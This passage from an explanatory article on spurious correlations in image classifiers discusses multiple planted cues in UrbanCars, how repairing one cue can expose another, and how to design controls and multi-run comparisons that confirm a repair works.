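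Waterbirds can't show whether a repair works on real exceptions, because all its pictures are composites. On the celebrity photographs, which are real, the group-robust objective raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 87.6% in Alavi's runs, and last-layer retraining raised it to 89.9%. Alavi also tried edits made by an image generator, which brought no improvement on the hair photographs. But automatic checks had rejected nearly all the relevant edits, so the link between hair and gender remained. On the datasets with backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the checks had changed the type of background. Before interpreting a failed repair, a developer should measure how strongly the cue and label are still correlated in the repaired sample.

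### Two cues in one sample

All these repairs assume that the developer knows the cue, and most benchmarks plant only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted cues. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car stands in front of a city or country scene, with a second object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the object each match the car type in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025) lists the counts for each type of car: both cues match in 3,610 pictures, only the object matches in 190, only the scene matches in 190, and neither matches in 10.

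The next table shows how many points of accuracy a network lost, relative to the training mix, when one or both cues disagreed with the car. "Cue labels" are the cues the researchers used to form groups.

| Training | Cue labels | Scene disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust objective | scene | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
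| Group-robust objective | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group-robust objective | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When the scene cue was repaired, the loss due to the scene fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the loss due to the other cue more than doubled. A developer who suspected only the scene would have measured the first change and considered the diagnosis confirmed, even though the classifier had become much worse on city cars next to cows.

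Methods that guess the groups from a network's early mistakes had the same trouble. After one pass through the training data, the network's predictions mostly followed the scene, but after two passes they followed the object about as much. Just Train Twice, for example, gives extra weight to the pictures that an early version of the network got wrong. When it used mistakes from the first pass, the scene lowered its accuracy by 8.1 points and the object by 13.3, compared with 23.3 and 5.3 when it used mistakes from the second.

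Li and colleagues' remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, plus one for unaltered images. Another layer predicts which alteration an image resembles and weights the others accordingly. The method needs no cue labels, but the developer must know which kinds of cue to alter.

They also found an unplanted cue in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle but no test pictures of cartons do. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and some carton pictures in a web collection used to train versions of CLIP have watermarks too.

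ImageNet gives weaker evidence than UrbanCars that suppressing one cue strengthens another. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the accuracy drop on unfamiliar textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points and increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the increase for cartons amounts to three pictures. Across all classes, the accuracy drop from the watermark hardly changed, from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

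### Why repairing one cue exposes another

Li and colleagues describe the second cue's larger effect as increased reliance. Under Alavi's analysis, the effect could be larger even if the network gives that cue no more weight than before. In a simple linear model, the car, the scene and the object each raise or lower the score for the correct label. Suppose the car contributes 3, the scene 2.5 and the object 2, and a prediction is correct when the total is positive.

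| Picture | Before the repair | After removing the scene's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 3 + 2.5 + 2 = 7.5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Only the object disagrees | 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Both disagree | 3 − 2.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The scene had been helping to offset the misleading object. Without it, the margin in the second row shrinks from 3.5 to 1, so ordinary variation between pictures will push more of them below zero. The worst group improves at the same time. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as the developer repairs more cues, although individual groups can get worse. The UrbanCars figures are consistent with this, since the loss when both cues disagreed shrank even in the rows where one of the losses for a single disagreeing cue grew.

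Alavi tested the prediction on photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Breaking the link between the background and the label lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Breaking the link between the watermark and the label lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repair, to 85.8% with the watermark repair, and to 98.2% with both. *MiMu* (2025) reports a related effect in training, where a network given a background cue and a watermark together relied less on the background than one given the background cue alone.

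### What a convincing confirmation needs

The final test needs real exceptions that played no part in training or in choosing the network. For the altered receipts, these are altered receipts from other shops and genuine ones from the suspected restaurant. The exceptions must be real because networks trained on pasted buildings or synthetic hotspot variants improved much more on artificial images than on real ones.

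The test also needs a control network that gets the same amount of extra data with the original link intact. If the accounts department adds 500 receipts that break the link between restaurant and alteration, the control should get 500 that preserve it, with the same share of altered receipts. The skin lesion example shows why that share matters. In Alavi's test with birds and watermarks, edits drawn at random from the same library, with the same budget, reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%. So about 10 of the 32 points the full repair gained didn't depend on choosing the right edits, though some of the random edits will have been relevant.

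A repair that removes images needs a control trained on the same reduced number of images. In one test on UrbanCars, Li and colleagues balanced car and scene by discarding images, and the drop in accuracy from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points. But balancing left only 800 of the 8,000 images, and a network trained on 800 images with car still linked to both scene and object might also have relied more on the object.

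| Errors on real exceptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fall with the repair but not in the control | The link caused them |
| Fall equally in both | More data helped, whatever the cue |
| Fall in neither | The link is still there, the network can't learn the target, or the diagnosis is wrong |
| Fall with the repair, but rise in another group | A second cue is probably involved |

One training run per network isn't enough for this comparison. Alavi's three runs with generated edits on UrbanCars had worst-group accuracies between 64.8% and 76.8%. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on digits placed over photographs, is a good example to follow. Hidayat generated five datasets, trained from four sets of starting weights on each, and calculated confidence intervals that allow for both kinds of variation. The thesis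 also compares a pair of small networks with one larger network of about the same total size. In one setting the larger network was 25 points more accurate, so a developer who compared the pair only with a single small network could attribute to pairing a gain that size alone can provide.

Hidayat also counted how often the prediction matched the label that went with the background. Such a count is useful in any repair. If the restaurant's template caused the errors, most of the genuine receipts that the classifier got wrong should be the restaurant's, and those are the errors that the repair should remove.

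The last requirement is to check for other cues by reporting results for every group before and after the repair. It helps to record changes in the score as well as changed labels. When Alavi planted eight cues in the pictures of cats and dogs, altering one rarely changed a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed labels found no cues in three of five runs, while a test based on the score found all eight. Repairing only four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.
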